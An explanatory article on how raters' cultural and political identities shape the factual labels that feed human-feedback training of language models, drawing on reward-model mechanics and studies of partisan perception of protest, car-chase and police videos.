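# How annotators' cultural identities shape the factual labels that become human feedback

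## From a rater's judgment to a training signal

Developers train AI language models partly on human feedback, meaning ratings and comparisons of model answers. This feedback comes from raters, or annotators, whom a company or research team pays or asks to judge text, images, video or a model's replies. Many of these judgments depend on a question of fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether footage matches its caption. Raters from different countries, political camps or religions sometimes answer such a question differently for the same item, and their answers still go into the training data.

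In a hypothetical rating task, a model has written two summaries of a six-minute video of demonstrators outside a building. The summaries are identical except for one sentence. In summary A, the protesters blocked the entrance; in summary B, they stood near it and did not block it. A rater watches the video, reads both summaries and picks the better one. Raters could plausibly disagree about which summary is accurate. In *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012), viewers with opposing cultural outlooks watched a video of a demonstration and disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed pedestrians.

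### How one choice reaches the model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences, such as the rater's choice between the two summaries, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

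Raters follow instructions written before they see any examples. When a developer buys data from an outside vendor, the two agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. These instructions determine how much a rater's choice depends on facts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early work on training summarizers this way, had labelers rate summaries on four axes. On coverage, a summary got 4 out of 7 if it lacked at least one important piece of information. On overall quality, labelers could consider all the other axes and anything else they felt was important. Under a rule like that, one rater may mark summary B down for its sentence about the entrance and another for its tone, and both may give it the same score.

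The rater then chooses between the two answers, and some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes early work with an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The developers reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference for A and a strong one became the same record. The chosen answer need not be correct, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative. If the protesters blocked one door and left another open, both summaries may be somewhat wrong, and the pair still becomes training data.

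Several raters may judge the same pair, and the team then has to decide what to do with their answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and draws on interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation teams. It divides the work into designing the task, managing annotators and collecting labels, assessing quality, and improving the labels or settling on a final set. At that last stage, many teams keep the majority label and treat it as a stand-in for the truth. Several interviewees believed that items in their own data were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for each because their downstream task required one. If six out of ten raters choose summary A, the merged record is "A preferred to B" and omits the other four raters' choices.

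Teams mostly check quality by measuring how much raters agree. Harvey and colleagues object that raters can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. This matters a good deal for the protest video, because a panel drawn from one political camp might agree almost perfectly about the entrance, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human preference data from the chipmaker NVIDIA, the developers took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and added a layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Training links that number to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

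P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks summary A over summary B. r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two summaries as answers to the same request, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If summary A scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 73 percent, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95 percent. A score has no meaning on its own because the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

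During training, developers adjust the reward model so that the formula gives the recorded choices as high a probability as possible. Technically, they minimize the negative logarithm of P, averaged over all the pairs, with the chosen answer in the place of A. The scores for a disputed pair then depend on how the team pooled the raters' choices. If the team kept all ten choices, six for A and four for B, the best fit for that pair alone scores A about 0.4 higher than B, regardless of why the raters disagreed. If the team kept only the majority label, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores widens, and only the other data and a short training run limit that gap.

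The formula has no term for why a rater preferred an answer, so a high r(A) can come from accuracy, good prose, or a sentence that pleased the raters' side. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people judge under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context. A labeler may even reward a confident answer that is wrong.

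In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce more answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its original version. If the reward model has learned to score summaries higher when they play down obstruction, the language model will tend to write more such summaries, including of protests that no rater watched.

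Developers vary this process. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also covers generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. Developers now get much of their feedback from AI models as well. Lambert, in an edition dated November 2026, says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

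### Four places where raters can differ

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that developers who train on such data assume that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal where raters disagree. For the protest video, a rater can come to choose summary B in at least four ways, all of which leave the same record.

Raters may perceive or believe different things. A banner hides the door for a few seconds, and a woman who was walking toward the door turns around and leaves. One rater concludes that the protesters stopped her, while another thinks she changed her mind and picks B. Neither can see the doorway clearly at that moment, so each relies on what seems likely for that kind of crowd.

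Raters may also read a word differently. Suppose everyone agrees that the crowd filled the main doorway and that visitors went in by a side door. One rater calls an entrance "blocked" when people have to go around, another only when nobody can get in. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Retesting will not expose the problem, because each rater is consistent. "Toxic" is even harder to judge, because the label may depend on who is speaking. If the protesters chant a slur that the group it once insulted has since reclaimed, raters may need to know who is chanting. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a similar example of a text containing a reclaimed slur, which nobody can classify as hate speech or not without knowing who wrote it.

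A rater's choice also depends on how much they care about each fact. Suppose two raters agree that the crowd shut the door for twenty seconds out of six minutes. One picks A because free access to the building matters more to her than anything else in the video. The other thinks A makes a minor incident the main event and smears a peaceful protest, so he picks B, although he knows that its sentence about the entrance is strictly speaking false.

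Finally, a rater may not report what he thinks. He may have seen the protesters block the door but pick B to help their cause, which survey researchers call expressive responding. Raters probably also often pick an answer without having formed a view, because the form has no "cannot tell" button. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In their experiments on two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority label on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Raters can be inconsistent for reasons other than lacking an opinion, so this figure does not directly measure how often they answer without one, but it shows how much a majority label can depend on which raters are included.

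A perception gap is a difference between groups in the facts they report about the same item, whatever its cause. If a researcher asks raters directly whether the protesters blocked the entrance, groups may answer differently because they perceived the event differently, interpret "blocked" differently, or are not equally willing to say so. A value gap is a difference in how good or bad the groups judge the same agreed facts to be. The forced choice between summaries A and B does not separate the two gaps.

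Published taxonomies classify disagreement in other ways. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* follows a 2015 scheme by Aroyo and Welty with three sources: an ambiguous task, an ambiguous input and the annotator's attitude. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement by data, task and annotator, and notes that these interact. An ambiguous sentence can split raters along group lines, so that a fault in the item looks like an effect of identity in the data. Harvey and colleagues list five sources. Error means that the annotator did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity means that the instructions leave the answer open, and impossibility means that the data leave it open. Subjectivity means that the answer depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions. Identity, in their narrow sense, means that the wrong kind of annotator did the job, such as an AI model in a task meant to gather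 human preferences.

These schemes suit a manager who has to decide what to repair, a decision that can affect whether annotators are paid. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the tasks were probably unclear. For the protest pair, though, the schemes are too coarse, because they tend to put what a rater believes happened and what a rater values under one heading. Footage from a second camera trained on the door could settle a disagreement about what happened, but not one about values.

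### Which labels count as factual

A factual label is a rater's answer to a question about what is the case. The answer may be wrong or disputed. The question "Did anyone who walked up to the door fail to get in?" calls for a factual label even if the banner makes it impossible to tell. Harvey and colleagues place annotation tasks on a range from the fairly objective, such as identifying who is speaking in a video, to the extremely subjective, such as determining what the speaker intends. They warn that some tasks that sound objective, such as identifying the skin tone of a person in a photograph, still depend on the annotator.

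"Threatening" is both descriptive and evaluative. The descriptive part covers how close the protester stood, what he shouted, and whether he raised a fist. The evaluative part is a standard for how much a bystander should have to put up with, and some disapproval of anyone who exceeds it. Two raters can agree on every movement in the video and still disagree about whether the protester was threatening. "Blocked" is closer to plain description, but it also depends on a threshold. Only the descriptive part of such a label is factual, and the label alone does not show which part the raters disagreed about.

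The questions in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (Kahan, Hoffman and Braman, 2009) range gradually from fact to verdict. About 1,350 Americans watched a police car chase from a real court case, *Scott v. Harris*, and answered five questions. Two asked whether the fleeing driver had put the public and the police at great or serious risk of death. The others asked whether the chase was worth the danger, how to divide the fault between driver and police, and whether the danger justified ramming the car. The first two are mostly factual, though "great" leaves some room for judgment, and the last asks for a verdict. The answers were correlated closely enough for the researchers to combine them into a single scale, which suited their question about agreement with the Supreme Court. However, a combined scale cannot separate differences in perception from differences in values. The correlation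 does not separate them either, since people's views of the facts might shape their verdicts, or their verdicts might shape their views of the facts.

A preference between two summaries can contain a factual label, even though it is not one itself. Sometimes the link is explicit, as in the preference data for mathematics that Lambert describes, where a correct solution automatically becomes the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. No automatic check exists for the protest video, so whatever the rater believes about the door serves as the answer key.

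### How researchers measure identity

To find out whether such beliefs differ between groups, researchers need to know which groups the raters belong to. There are several ways to ask, and Kahan and colleagues used most of them in the car-chase study. They recorded participants' gender, race, age, income, education, region, and whether they lived in a city. They asked for party (Republican, Democrat or neither) and ideology on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. They also measured worldview, a person's general outlook on how society should be ordered, with two scales based on the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas.

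The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale concerns whether rights, duties and offices should depend on fixed attributes such as gender, race and class. Agreeing that many problems come from the decline of the family in which the man works and the woman stays home counts toward hierarchy; agreeing that society must dramatically reduce inequalities of wealth, race and sex counts toward egalitarianism. The individualism–communitarianism scale concerns who is responsible for a person's welfare. Agreeing that too many people expect society to do for them what they should do for themselves counts toward individualism. Participants answered these items several weeks before they saw the video. Both scales were internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely a scale's items go together) of about 0.85, where 0.70 is the usual minimum. The researchers split people at the median of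 each scale, so a "hierarch" in this study is someone more hierarchical than the median of an American sample.

Studies that span countries tend to rely on geography. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) assign raters to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers in the long-running World Values Survey. The zones come from a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression, which together account for over 70 percent of the variation between countries. The zones reflect shared values and history more than distance, so the "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines.

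These measures are not interchangeable, partly because a demographic category can reflect several things at once. Kahan and colleagues expected African Americans to see the car chase differently because they were more likely to have had bad experiences with the police or to know people who had. They expected women to differ from men because gender correlates with egalitarian and liberal values. The first prediction rests largely on experience and the second uses gender as a proxy for values, yet both would appear in the results as demographic differences. Political self-placement has its own weakness. Kahan and colleagues note that most Americans take at best a modest interest in politics, and they argue that worldview guides such people better than ideology does.

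The worldview scales come closer to measuring values, but their items are about American disputes and their reliability figures come from American respondents. Anyone using them on raters in Egypt or Indonesia would first have to check that the items mean the same thing there, just as they would with the word "helpful."

Geography is an even cruder proxy for culture, and the choice of geographic measure matters. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that reported both demographics and geography, and found eight. None recorded which culture the raters identified with. Most gave country of birth, residence or nationality, and only two gave all three. The researchers prefer country of birth or longest residence to current residence, since a recent immigrant may not have adopted local values. They also prefer birth to nationality, because a rater with two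 passports may report whichever brings better pay on a crowdwork platform. Even so, in six of the datasets, cultural zone helped explain safety ratings after the researchers had accounted for standard demographics. But cultural zones don't capture divisions within a country. Two American raters, one firmly hierarchical and the other firmly egalitarian, would be in the same zone, so a disagreement between them about the protesters at the door would look like a difference between two individuals.

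## Experiments in which viewers of one video report different events

Psychologists have long known that two people from the same country can watch the same film and report different things. In 1954 Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril published *They Saw a Game*, a study of students at two Ivy League colleges whose football teams had played each other. The Cultural Cognition Project (2014), the Yale research group behind the protest experiment, describes how the students watched film of the game and judged disputed penalty calls. Students at both colleges were much more likely to find a mistake in a call against their own team than in a call against the other. Hastorf and Cantril concluded that loyalty had unconsciously shaped what the students saw. Psychologists now call this motivated cognition, the tendency to perceive and process information in ways that suit one's values and wishes.

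The football study has some weaknesses as evidence about perception. The students were not randomly assigned to their colleges, so the two groups may have differed in more than loyalty. Students at one college might have known the players better, for example. A penalty call also combines a fact, such as whether one player hit another after the whistle, with a judgment about whether the contact deserved a penalty.

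### One protest with two causes

To isolate the effect of loyalty, an experimenter would have to change which side a viewer is on while keeping the viewer and the film the same. Kahan and colleagues came close to this in *They Saw a Protest* by changing what viewers were told the protest was about.

The researchers first needed a film that could pass for either a protest against abortion or a protest at a military recruitment center. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, stock footage didn't work because the people who demonstrate at these two kinds of protest tend to look very different. The researchers instead used footage from the winter of 2009, when members of the Westboro church, notorious for preaching hatred of gay people, visited Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large counter-demonstration. They picked usable scenes from 90 minutes of footage. In a pretest, judges and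 lawyers believed what they were told about the protest's cause and location, whichever version they heard.

Participants played jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked access to a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately. Participants watched the video, reported what they had seen, and decided whether the protesters' conduct counted as threatening, intimidating or blocking under a law the researchers supplied. The researchers told a random half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were standing outside an abortion clinic. They told the other half that the protesters were outside a campus recruitment center and objected to "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then kept openly gay people out of the military.

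Crossing the two worldview scales gives four groups. The table shows the share of each group who reported that the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

| Worldview | Told "abortion clinic" | Told "recruitment center" | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | +35 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | +21 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | −21 |
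| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | −31 |

Hierarchs of both kinds reported blocking less often when they believed the protest was against abortion, and egalitarians of both kinds reported it more often. In three of the four groups, the majority answer changed with what viewers believed the protest was about. A project that pooled such labels by majority vote could therefore record opposite facts about the same footage, depending on the caption raters saw.

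Random assignment makes this the strongest design of the video studies described here. Because chance decided who heard which story, the two halves of each group should be alike in eyesight, patience, experience of protests and everything else except for chance differences, which leaves the story about the cause as the only systematic difference. If hierarchical communitarians were more tolerant of crowds, or called a door "blocked" only when nobody could get through, they would report less blocking in both versions. Neither habit could produce a difference of 35 points between two halves of the same group.

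The table also shows that using only one version could have been misleading. Hierarchical individualists reported blocking more often than egalitarian communitarians in both versions, by 48 points for the recruitment center and by 6 points for the clinic. A researcher who had used only the recruitment-center version might have attributed the whole 48 points to dislike of the protesters' cause, while one who had used only the clinic version would have found hardly any gap. Part of the difference between the two groups seems to be a general readiness to see obstruction, whatever the protesters' cause. The percentages are not very precise, because each comes from only one of eight cells (four groups in two versions), so the 6-point gap could easily be chance.

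The researchers could assign causes at random but not worldviews, so they can be confident that the cause changed people's answers, and in opposite directions in different groups. They can be less sure that worldview determined the direction, because something correlated with it, such as religion, might have done so instead.

It is also unclear how the protesters' cause affected viewers' answers. Viewers may have defined "blocking" more strictly for protesters they liked, but this probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Answers about whether the protesters screamed in pedestrians' faces shifted in a similar way, and the meaning of screaming in someone's face is less open to argument. The same shift could have occurred because viewers expected different behavior at each kind of protest, even if none of them wanted a particular answer, or because some answered insincerely.

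The researchers favor the explanation that this process is unconscious. Under American free-speech law, the state may punish conduct such as obstruction but not a message, so jurors are supposed to ignore what the protesters stand for. The Cultural Cognition Project calls it "cognitive illiberalism" when people committed to this kind of neutrality unknowingly fit the facts to their own idea of a good life. The shift between the two versions is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't measure what the viewers were aware of.

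### A chase that the Supreme Court thought spoke for itself

The car-chase study showed all viewers the same film under the same conditions. Its advantage is that the film was evidence in a real case, and the US Supreme Court had declared only one interpretation of it reasonable.

The chase took place in Georgia one night in March 2001. Police clocked Victor Harris driving at 73 miles per hour where the limit was 55, and he fled when they tried to stop him. About six minutes and nine miles later, Officer Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car, and the crash left Harris paralyzed. Harris sued, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether a jury needed to hear the case. An American judge may decide a suit without a jury if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

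Courts had already described the chase very differently. The court of appeals, which had to view the facts in the light most favorable to Harris, described mostly empty roads and a driver who stayed in control, slowed for turns and usually signaled. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices, described a car that raced along at night, swerved around more than a dozen others and ran several red lights. The Court put the video on its website and said it was happy to let the tape "speak for itself". Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same tape and thought it confirmed the lower court's account.

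Kahan and colleagues drew a sample from an online panel of about 40,000 American adults. In the autumn of 2007, participants read a list of facts on which both sides agreed, including the speed, the length of the chase and Harris's injuries. They then watched about six minutes of film from the pursuing police cars. Four of the five questions asked them to agree or disagree on a six-point scale, and the fifth, about fault, offered five options.

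| What viewers judged | Overall answer | What the question asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | Solid majority agreed strongly or moderately | Mostly fact |
| Harris put the police at serious risk of death | Solid majority agreed strongly or moderately | Mostly fact |
| The chase was not worth the danger, and police should have tried to arrest him later | 45% agreed | Prediction and value |
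| Who was at fault for the risk to the public | 74% Harris, 19% both equally, 8% the police | Cause and blame |
| The danger justified ending the chase in a way that risked Harris's life | About 75% agreed | Fact and value |

Most viewers therefore agreed with the Court. Even on the most closely divided question, whether the chase was worth the danger, the larger group thought it was. Majority labels would have matched the Court's view on every item. But the Court went further and claimed that no reasonable jury could disagree, while about a quarter of the viewers thought the ramming was not justified.

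Disagreement with the Court was more common in some groups than in others. African Americans gave answers more favorable to Harris on all five items, as did Democrats compared with Republicans, liberals compared with conservatives, and egalitarians compared with hierarchs. Communitarians did so compared with individualists on every item except the risk to the public. People with lower incomes also leaned toward Harris, but people with less education leaned toward the police, as did married people, which the researchers had not expected. Women leaned slightly toward Harris, but the difference was only marginally significant. Living in a city made no difference. When the researchers held the other characteristics constant, being African American had the largest effect across the items. That estimate is based on a small group, about 80 African Americans, who made up 6 percent of the sample.

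Answers to the third, fourth and fifth questions cannot show how much of this disagreement is a perception gap, because each question mixes facts with values. To judge whether the chase was worth the danger, for example, a viewer has to estimate how easily the police could have found Harris the next day and decide how much it matters that a man who runs from the police gets caught.

The two questions about risk are better evidence, but the answers to them differed less consistently. With the other characteristics held constant, the hierarchy–egalitarianism scale had a fairly large effect on every item except the risk to the public. The affected items included the risk to the police, so egalitarians and hierarchs differed in more than their values. The researchers also used the data to estimate how typical members of different groups would respond. Their imagined liberal viewers, a social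 worker in Philadelphia and a professor in Vermont, tended to agree somewhat hesitantly that the chase had put lives at risk, but were much firmer in holding the police at least as responsible as Harris.

Older viewers differed from younger ones almost entirely in their values rather than in the facts they reported. Justice Stevens, who was 87, had suggested that his colleagues would have been less alarmed if they had learned to drive on two-lane roads. Older viewers were more likely to say that the chase was not worth the danger and that the ramming was not justified, but they did not rate Harris's driving as any less risky to the public or the police.

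Kahan and colleagues explain the group differences mainly by motivated cognition. In one theory they draw on, people who morally disapprove of someone more readily see that person as having caused harm. In another, people protect their standing in a group by holding its common beliefs. The results fit these theories, but also the simpler explanation that the differences come from bad experiences with the police. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has nothing like the second story in the protest experiment.

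All the viewers knew that the chase had ended in a serious crash, which could have made the danger look greater in hindsight. Because they all knew this, hindsight is a bigger problem for the overall percentages than for comparisons between groups. Kahan and colleagues also warn against reading the results as a forecast of a trial, because real jurors hear arguments and talk to each other before they decide. The study recorded what people thought on their own after one viewing, which is more like most annotation work than like a jury's deliberation.

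### Separate scales for facts, fairness and blame

Unlike the car-chase study, Sommers's *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (2016) measured what people saw separately from what they thought of it. For her first study, she reanalyzed a survey that researchers at Yale, New York University and the American Bar Foundation had conducted for another purpose. It covered 1,361 Americans in fifteen cities.

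Participants rated how strongly they identified with the police, including whether most officers in their neighborhood had a similar background to theirs and would approve of how they lived. They also watched three clips of real arrests in random order. In the first, a white man is rude to a white officer and refuses to follow his directions, and the officer restrains him by force. In the second, a Black man starts a physical confrontation with two white officers, who try to subdue him. In the third, which is much calmer, a white officer questions a shirtless Black man, who is polite but confused, and leads him away in handcuffs.

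After each clip, participants answered three kinds of question. The factual items included whether the officer displayed or used a weapon, whether he threatened to use physical force, and whether the citizen complied with his requests. The fairness items asked, among other things, whether the officer treated the citizen with respect and made decisions in fair ways. The overall items asked whether he had behaved appropriately and whether he should face punishment. Sommers averaged each set into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores more favorable to the police, and put identification on a seven-point scale as well. She then estimated how much each score rises with each extra point of identification:

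| Clip | Factual | Fairness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resistant citizen | .14 | .24 | .28 |
| Aggressive citizen | .14 | .24 | .32 |
| Confused citizen | .09 | .21 | .19 |

All nine slopes are modest but statistically distinguishable from zero. For the resistant citizen, the model predicts a factual score 0.84 points higher for a viewer at the top of the identification scale than for one at the bottom. The predicted difference is 1.44 points on fairness and 1.68 points overall.

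The factual column matters most here. People who identified with the police were less likely to report that the officer had shown a weapon. Whether an officer showed a weapon is about as plain a question of fact as a survey about an arrest can include, so viewers disagreed about the facts as well as about how officers ought to behave. However, the fairness and overall slopes are about 1.7 to 2.3 times as large as the factual slopes for the same clips, so viewers' attitudes to the police seem to have influenced their evaluations considerably more than their reports of what happened.

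Some of the gap in fairness judgments could come from the gap in factual judgments, since a viewer who thinks the officer pulled a weapon on a cooperative man has good reason to call the officer unfair. The nine slopes treat each kind of judgment separately, so they do not show how much of the fairness gap would remain between viewers who agreed about the facts. To measure a difference in values alone, an experimenter would have to tell all the viewers what happened and then ask only for their evaluation.

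The factual slopes may be too small. Items on the factual scale were less closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha of .71) than those on the scales for fairness (.88) and the overall judgment (.89). If the factual items measured rather different things, some may have had an obvious answer that nobody disputed, and averaging those in would dilute the effect of the disputed ones. Random error in the answers shrinks a slope if the researcher first standardizes the scores, but Sommers appears to use the original units, where it mostly makes the estimate less precise. Even the usual correction for standardized scores, which divides each slope by the square root of alpha, would only raise the first factual slope from .14 to about .17 and the fairness slope from .24 to about .26, so random error can't explain most of the difference.

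A few of the factual items also involve judgment. Whether the officer used insulting language depends on what a viewer finds insulting, and whether the citizen complied depends on how much hesitation counts as refusal. Sommers acknowledges that the line between objective and subjective items is blurry. She had an independent coder rate each statement from completely objective to completely subjective, and the coder placed every factual item on the objective side of the midpoint. One coder is a weak check, however, and results for each item would be better evidence about perception than the average is.

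More seriously, researchers cannot randomly assign how strongly people identify with the police. People who identify strongly with the police may know more about arrest procedure or may have had easier encounters with officers, and either could affect how they interpret a clip. A random half of the participants answered questions about their attitudes before watching the clips, and the other half answered them afterward. The results were the same, which ruled out the alternative explanation that the clips had shaped people's attitudes rather than the reverse.

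Among viewers with similar levels of identification, African Americans were less favorable to the police on the factual scale for both clips with a Black citizen. For the clip of the confused man, the difference was .24 points, as much as the model predicts for a difference of nearly three points in identification. Yet judgments of fairness and overall judgments of that clip did not differ significantly by race. This looks like a difference in perception without a difference in values, the opposite of what age produced in the car-chase study. Sommers is cautious about this result because only three of the six comparisons involving a Black citizen and white officers showed an effect of race.

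Other experiments give the main pattern some support. Sommers cites three studies by Yael Granot and colleagues, with 255 students and local residents in all, that tracked viewers' eye movements. The same split appeared among viewers who often looked at the officer but not among those who looked at him less. Related work used silent films and films of fights between a Green team and a Blue team. Viewers had no earlier dealings with these invented teams, so a split over those fights is harder to attribute to experience.

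### Video against written accounts

Many Americans expected police cameras to reduce this kind of disagreement. In 2014, a white officer shot Michael Brown, an unarmed Black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri, and the shooting was not filmed. In a poll taken there three months later, 71 percent of white respondents but 9 percent of African American respondents believed the officer had been seriously injured before he fired. In a national poll that December, 87 percent of respondents thought body cameras for police were a good idea.

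Sommers designed her second study to see whether film narrows such gaps. She used a 49-second clip of a 2009 arrest in Louisiana, in which a sheriff's deputy stops a motorist, Donel Stogner, who is hiding something in his fist. The deputy slams Stogner's head against the car and puts him in a chokehold. Stogner died in the encounter, but the clip ends while he is still struggling, and no participant learned of his death.

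One group of participants watched the clip. Another read two conflicting accounts, one in the voice of the deputy and one in the voice of the motorist. In the motorist's account, the deputy attacks him "out of nowhere" and punches him in the back of the head. In the deputy's account, he strikes the back of the motorist's neck to knock an object loose from the motorist's mouth. A third group read a single account by a neutral observer, which Sommers got by having people who didn't know the study's purpose watch the clip and describe it. The last group read only the deputy's account.

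Identification with the police affected people's judgments in all four groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. This does not prove that film and text are equally open to bias, because a study can miss a small difference. Sommers says only that evidence for an advantage of video is lacking. She added one group, which read only the deputy's account, a few days after the others, so assignment to that group was not random. Excluding it made video look slightly worse by comparison.

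Participants given the neutral account read one of two short descriptions, so they had no blurry footage to interpret and no choice of where to look. If their answers still varied with their attitude to the police, at least part of the perception gap must arise after people see or read about an action, when they decide what it counts as. The same could then happen to raters who read a model's written answers.

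Some footage does settle disputes. Sommers set aside cases in which a video exposes a lie, such as the killing of Walter Scott in South Carolina in 2015. The officer first said that he had felt threatened and that Scott had taken his Taser. A bystander's video showed Scott running away, fifteen to twenty feet off, when the officer fired. Other police did not rally around the officer as they often do, and prosecutors quickly charged him with murder. In these experiments, by contrast, viewers can see the event but have to work out who was threatening whom.

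Unlike written accounts, video made participants who identified strongly with the police more confident in their judgments, but not those who identified weakly. If a team gave extra weight to raters who said they were sure, footage like this could shift the pooled label toward one group's view without making it more accurate.

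## Whether such raters see differently, remember differently or take sides

In all of these experiments, people gave different answers about the same film. To answer, a viewer looks at part of the screen, interprets what is there, remembers it, matches the memory to the words of a question and decides what to tell the researcher. A perception gap can arise at any of these steps. Suppose again that raters disagree about whether protesters blocked a door. There are at least six possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

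| Explanation | How the raters differ | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | They look at different parts of the picture | The gap shrinks when everyone looks at the same place |
| Memory | They store or recall different events | The gap grows with delay and shrinks if they can replay the film |
| Prior beliefs | They expect different conduct and fill in unclear moments accordingly | The gap is wide for blurred footage and narrow for clear footage |
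| Motivated reasoning | They demand more proof of whatever embarrasses their group | The gap depends on whose side is on screen, even among people with the same expectations |
| Word threshold | They need more or less obstruction before they say "blocked" | The gap is the same whatever the protesters' cause |
| Expressive responding | They believe the same thing but report different things | The gap shrinks when an honest answer pays, and appears even on obvious questions |

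The protest experiment rules out only a fixed word threshold as the whole explanation. The other explanations, alone or together, could account for its results.

### Where viewers looked

In *Justice is not blind*, Granot, Balcetis and colleagues (2014) tested the role of attention in a series of eye-tracking studies. In the police studies, participants said how strongly they identified with the police, then watched a clip of an officer struggling with a civilian while a device secretly recorded their eye movements. Afterward they said how incriminating they found the officer's actions and how severely he should be punished.

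Pacific Standard's *Let's Watch the Video—and Confirm Our Prejudices* reports that, among viewers who kept their eyes on the officer, those who identified weakly with him wanted a harsher punishment than those who identified strongly. Identification made no such difference among viewers whose gaze wandered around the screen. A second clip, shown to 139 people, produced the same pattern.

The disagreement was widest among people who watched the officer closely. A simple attention account doesn't quite predict this, because it holds that people disagree when one watches the officer's hands and another watches the civilian's. Dan Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, interpreted the study as showing biased sampling, in which viewers look mostly at the person they are motivated to see as the wrongdoer. He had previously assumed that the bias arose in recollection, when people fit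 remembered images to a familiar story. Groups may well differ in where they look, but people who all watched the officer closely and still reached opposite judgments must also have interpreted him differently.

People who stare at the officer may simply care more about the police, in which case their gaze would reflect strong feelings and have no effect of its own. The researchers therefore ran a version in which they randomly assigned each participant a person to focus on. Granot told Yale's student newspaper that the difference between groups vanished when people did not stare (*Video evidence not immune from bias*, Yale Daily News, 2014). The random assignment makes this better evidence that close looking widens the split.

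The studies are limited as evidence about factual labels because they mainly measured punishment, and two viewers could see the same shove but differ about the penalty. The samples were also small for comparing subgroups, since showing that an effect is larger in one subgroup than in another takes many more people than showing the effect itself.

### What viewers remembered

*How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* (Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson, 2021) used questions that were closer to plain fact. The researchers recruited Americans through the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk and analyzed answers from 351 of them. Everyone watched the same 87-second compilation from the Women's March of January 2017, a peaceful protest prompted largely by Donald Trump's inauguration. The researchers told participants to pay very close attention because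 detailed questions would follow.

Participants then reported how many times they had seen each of fifteen things. Four of them were in the film. Of the eleven that were not, nine would have reflected badly on the protesters and two were neutral. The table gives the share of each group who reported seeing a thing at least once. "Trump supporters" are people who had voted for him or said they would have.

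| Item | In the film? | Trump supporters | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking windows | No | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Burning things | No | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Fights or brawls | No | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| Misspelled signs | No | 36.7% | 20.3% |
| Pets or animals | No | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Signs with cartoons | No | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| References to Trump | Yes | 47.7% | 59.9% |
| Signs with curse words | Yes | 43.1% | 33.1% |
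| American flags | Yes | 45.0% | 54.5% |
| Pink hats | Yes | 62.4% | 68.2% |

Trump supporters reported an average of 1.61 of the nine damaging events that never happened, compared with 0.90 for the others. The two groups were equally likely to report neutral things that weren't there, such as pets and cartoons. If Trump supporters had been careless or had tended to say yes to everything, they would have reported more of these too.

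The groups also reported a similar number of the real items, 1.98 and 2.16 out of four. Differences in opposite directions may have canceled out in these totals, since Trump supporters reported the curse words more often and the flags less often. However, only the references to Trump showed a statistically reliable difference among the four real items.

Most people in both groups correctly reported no broken windows, so a majority vote would have removed that error. It would have done worse on duller items. A majority in each group reported cartoons that did not exist, and at most half of each group noticed the signs with curse words. The film contained nine American flags, but a panel of Trump supporters would have voted that there were none, while a panel of the others would have voted that there were some.

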